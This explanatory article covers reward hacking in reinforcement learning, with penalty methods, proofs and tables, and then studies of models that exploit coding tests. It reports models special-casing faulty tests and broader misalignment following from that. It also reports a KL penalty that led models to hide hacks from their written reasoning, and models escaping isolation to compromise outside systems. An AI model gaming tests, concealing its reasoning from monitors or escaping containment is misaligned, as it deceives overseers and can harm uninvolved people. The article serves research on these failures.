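Their threshold uses a narrower sense of "hacking" than usual. In the earlier example, tilting raised false positives from 2% to 18% of outputs, but the policy would not count as hacking because correct outputs also rose, from 8% to 72%.

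A proxy can satisfy the definition and still have a dangerous flaw. Suppose it overrates a one-in-a-million state by 100 standard deviations of the true reward and is accurate everywhere else. If that state is otherwise typical, the correlation is still 0.995. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately allow such errors because they found that realistic proxies can be arbitrarily wrong in states the reference policy rarely reaches.

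### Penalising the states a policy visits

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a penalty should compare the situations two policies get into as well as the actions they choose. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{ s_t = s, a_t = a } ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy's average reward depends only on this distribution.

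In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy chooses insulin doses. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so training favours slightly smaller doses. Each dose is much like one the reference policy might give, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. This holds for KL, χ² and a broad family of similar divergences, however the developer scales the penalty. In the key part of their counterexample, an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a small chance of moving to a bad state, where it then stays. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, but it agrees with the true reward often enough elsewhere that the two are positively correlated overall.

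Suppose the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 2%. The divergence is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but with γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time spent there falls from about a half to a third. If we shrink the chances of leaving and lengthen the horizon in proportion, the average divergence approaches zero but the loss stays about the same.

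The data-processing inequality still holds, because it concerns the total divergence. In this example the discounted total stays at about 0.13 nats as the horizon grows, which is enough to allow a loss of this size. The problem arises because the penalty is on the average divergence per step, while the effects build up over the whole episode.

For a language model that answers a prompt once, the KL penalty on states equals the KL penalty on actions, summed over tokens, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The two penalties can differ for agents that use tools, because the environment may be partly random and different actions may lead to the same state. A penalty on states then ignores harmless differences in how the agent reaches a state. But it can protect only what the state records. If the state includes a patient's glucose but not kidney function,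 the penalty does not cover kidney damage.

### A lower bound on true reward

Let ΔV be a policy's gain in average true reward over the reference policy, and Δr its gain in average proxy reward. Let σ_V and σ_r be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and ρ their correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [ Δr/σ_r − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

Here χ² is the average ratio of the two occupancy measures minus 1, without the factor of one half in the earlier formula. The bound applies only if the policy avoids states and actions that the reference policy never reaches.

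The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is r − ρV, which has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore raise the average proxy reward by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and any gain beyond that must come from true reward.

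For example, when ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the unexplained part of the proxy can contribute at most 0.6 standard deviations to a rise in the proxy. If the proxy rises by 0.9, at least 0.3 must come from the true reward, which must have risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the bound does not guarantee that the true reward rose at all.

The same inequality limits the proxy's own gain to √χ² standard deviations. The guarantee is therefore positive only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − ρ²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. That threshold is 60% for a correlation of 0.8 and 87% for a correlation of 0.5, so with a weak proxy the guarantee is positive only if the policy turns almost all its drift into proxy reward.

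The bound suggests maximising

Δr − σ_r · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

The reference policy scores zero on this objective, so the best policy scores at least zero and cannot have a lower true reward than the reference policy. This rules out hacking in their sense but doesn't guarantee improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a case where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero. A developer also has to estimate ρ without being able to compute the true reward everywhere.

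### Results in four environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties in the traffic and diabetes simulators, a pandemic simulator and a chat model. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In all three simulators, the reference policy imitates existing controllers or strategies. The chat model has 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model, and the score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for true reward.

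The researchers estimated how much the visited states differ by training a second network to distinguish the policy's states from the reference policy's. The network's confidence provides an estimate of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, which the algorithm uses to lower the reward for unusual states.

The table gives the median true reward from five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and diabetes results are in thousands.

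| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| χ², states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
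| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising states had the clearest advantage in the diabetes simulator, where the best such penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while penalties on actions alone gave no improvement. In the traffic simulator, the best penalty on states closed 84% of the gap and the best penalty on actions closed 73%. In the pandemic simulator, penalties on actions made practically no difference, and the best penalty on states closed only 21% of the gap.

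The researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a developer normally couldn't do, and the choice had a large effect. In the traffic simulator, the χ² penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of −1.15 thousand at the best weight but −54 thousand at a quarter of that weight. Even at the best weight, results for the KL penalty on traffic states varied widely between runs.

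A heavier penalty was not always safe either. In the diabetes simulator, the policy trained with the largest weight for the χ² penalty on states and actions scored −113 thousand, well below the reference policy. In theory, a penalty stronger than the bound requires should still prevent hacking. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the practical algorithm, probably because the second network only estimates the divergence and training doesn't reach the optimum.

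Another experiment used a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The χ² penalty on states and actions raised the true reward from the reference policy's 5.86 to 9.17, while the best penalty on actions alone reached 6.33. Training directly on the true reward reached 8.54, so it isn't a reliable upper limit on performance.

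The chat results can test only the choice of divergence, because penalties on states and actions are equivalent in that setting. In the median of five runs, GPT-4o-mini chose the χ² model's answers over the reference model's in 52.8% of comparisons, and the KL model's in 51.5%. One KL run fell to 12%, while every χ² run stayed above 50%. This suggests that χ² gives more reliable results, but there are too few runs to be sure.

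### Programs that pass the tests but fail their purpose

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the wider consequences of hacking coding tests in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the result: models that learned to exploit flaws in Anthropic's production coding environments became misaligned more broadly. If so, rewarding a bad program also affects how the model behaves on other tasks. A KL penalty measured only on coding prompts would not directly limit those changes.

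Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with open models. *Preliminary investigation*, the institute's 2026 follow-up, describes the set-up. The prompt told the models about flaws in the test environment and asked them not to exploit these flaws. The reward for the code depended only on passing the tests, and the models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems honestly. They learned to exploit the flaws anyway.

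According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the reproduction used two Olmo-3 models and two GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems. The models reliably learned to hack, but broader misalignment appeared in only some models and runs. These results give stronger support to the first part of Anthropic's finding, that models learn to hack, than to the second, that broader misalignment follows.

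UK AISI's follow-up found that a KL penalty can lead a model to hack without mentioning the hack in its written reasoning. The researchers suspect that the penalty keeps the reasoning close to the reference model's while the reward still changes the final code. The result is preliminary, and they are unsure whether it applies to production training.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect this is because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a hack from one problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried hacks across problems much more readily.

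When a model pursues a score, its actions can also affect people who have nothing to do with the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Honest programs that teach hacking

Even a program that does exactly what the developer wants can have an unwanted effect as training data. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini learned to hack more often from examples that contained no hacks.

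The researchers used coding problems with several test cases each, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to include a special case for the wrong one, and the researchers counted any such program as a hack. They first generated solutions with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and the model hacked 28% of the time.

They then drew ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and used a language model to remove any remaining hacks. One researcher also checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed, which left 146 examples. The researchers then deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

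On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. It hacked nearly as often as a model given ordinary training on examples that were all hacks. One commenter objected to this comparison because the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, which could teach the model to hack only when told to. Hacking fell in the more informative control, where the model was trained on honest examples with the prompt left unchanged.

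The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. A language model judged that half of the honest solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model considered adding a special case for the faulty test, but decided to start with the correct method and wrote an honest one-line program, which a filter that checks only the code would accept.

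Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10% of its answers and does it in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. In the training examples, the model considers special-casing 30% of the time but never does it. A model that matched these examples perfectly would never hack. But a partly trained model might consider special-casing 25% of the time and follow through in 40% of those cases, which doubles its hacking rate to 10%.

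This account also fits the results for other models. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. A model that regularly considers hacking has less to learn from the suspicious reasoning and more from the honest endings. For every model, however, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

The transfer between models also helps rule out subliminal learning as an explanation, in which a model picks up a trait from subtle patterns in text written by a copy of itself. Subliminal learning may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers first found it in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. However, they tested only this kind of coding task, and say the effect is almost certainly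 not why leading models hack today.

The equivalence between filtering and KL-penalised training applies to the reference model's own passing outputs for the same prompt. The examples in this experiment came from a prompt that encouraged hacking, so the result doesn't contradict the equivalence. But developers sometimes generate examples with a special prompt and then train without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. When they do, filtering the final answers doesn't remove everything the prompt added.

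Developers could also filter out suspicious reasoning. This might remove much of the problem, but a filter that relies on the model's stated intentions would miss any it leaves out. The researchers agreed with commenters that training on the honest programs without any reasoning would be a useful next test. If hacking still rose, the programs themselves would have to be the cause, and filtering the reasoning would not help.
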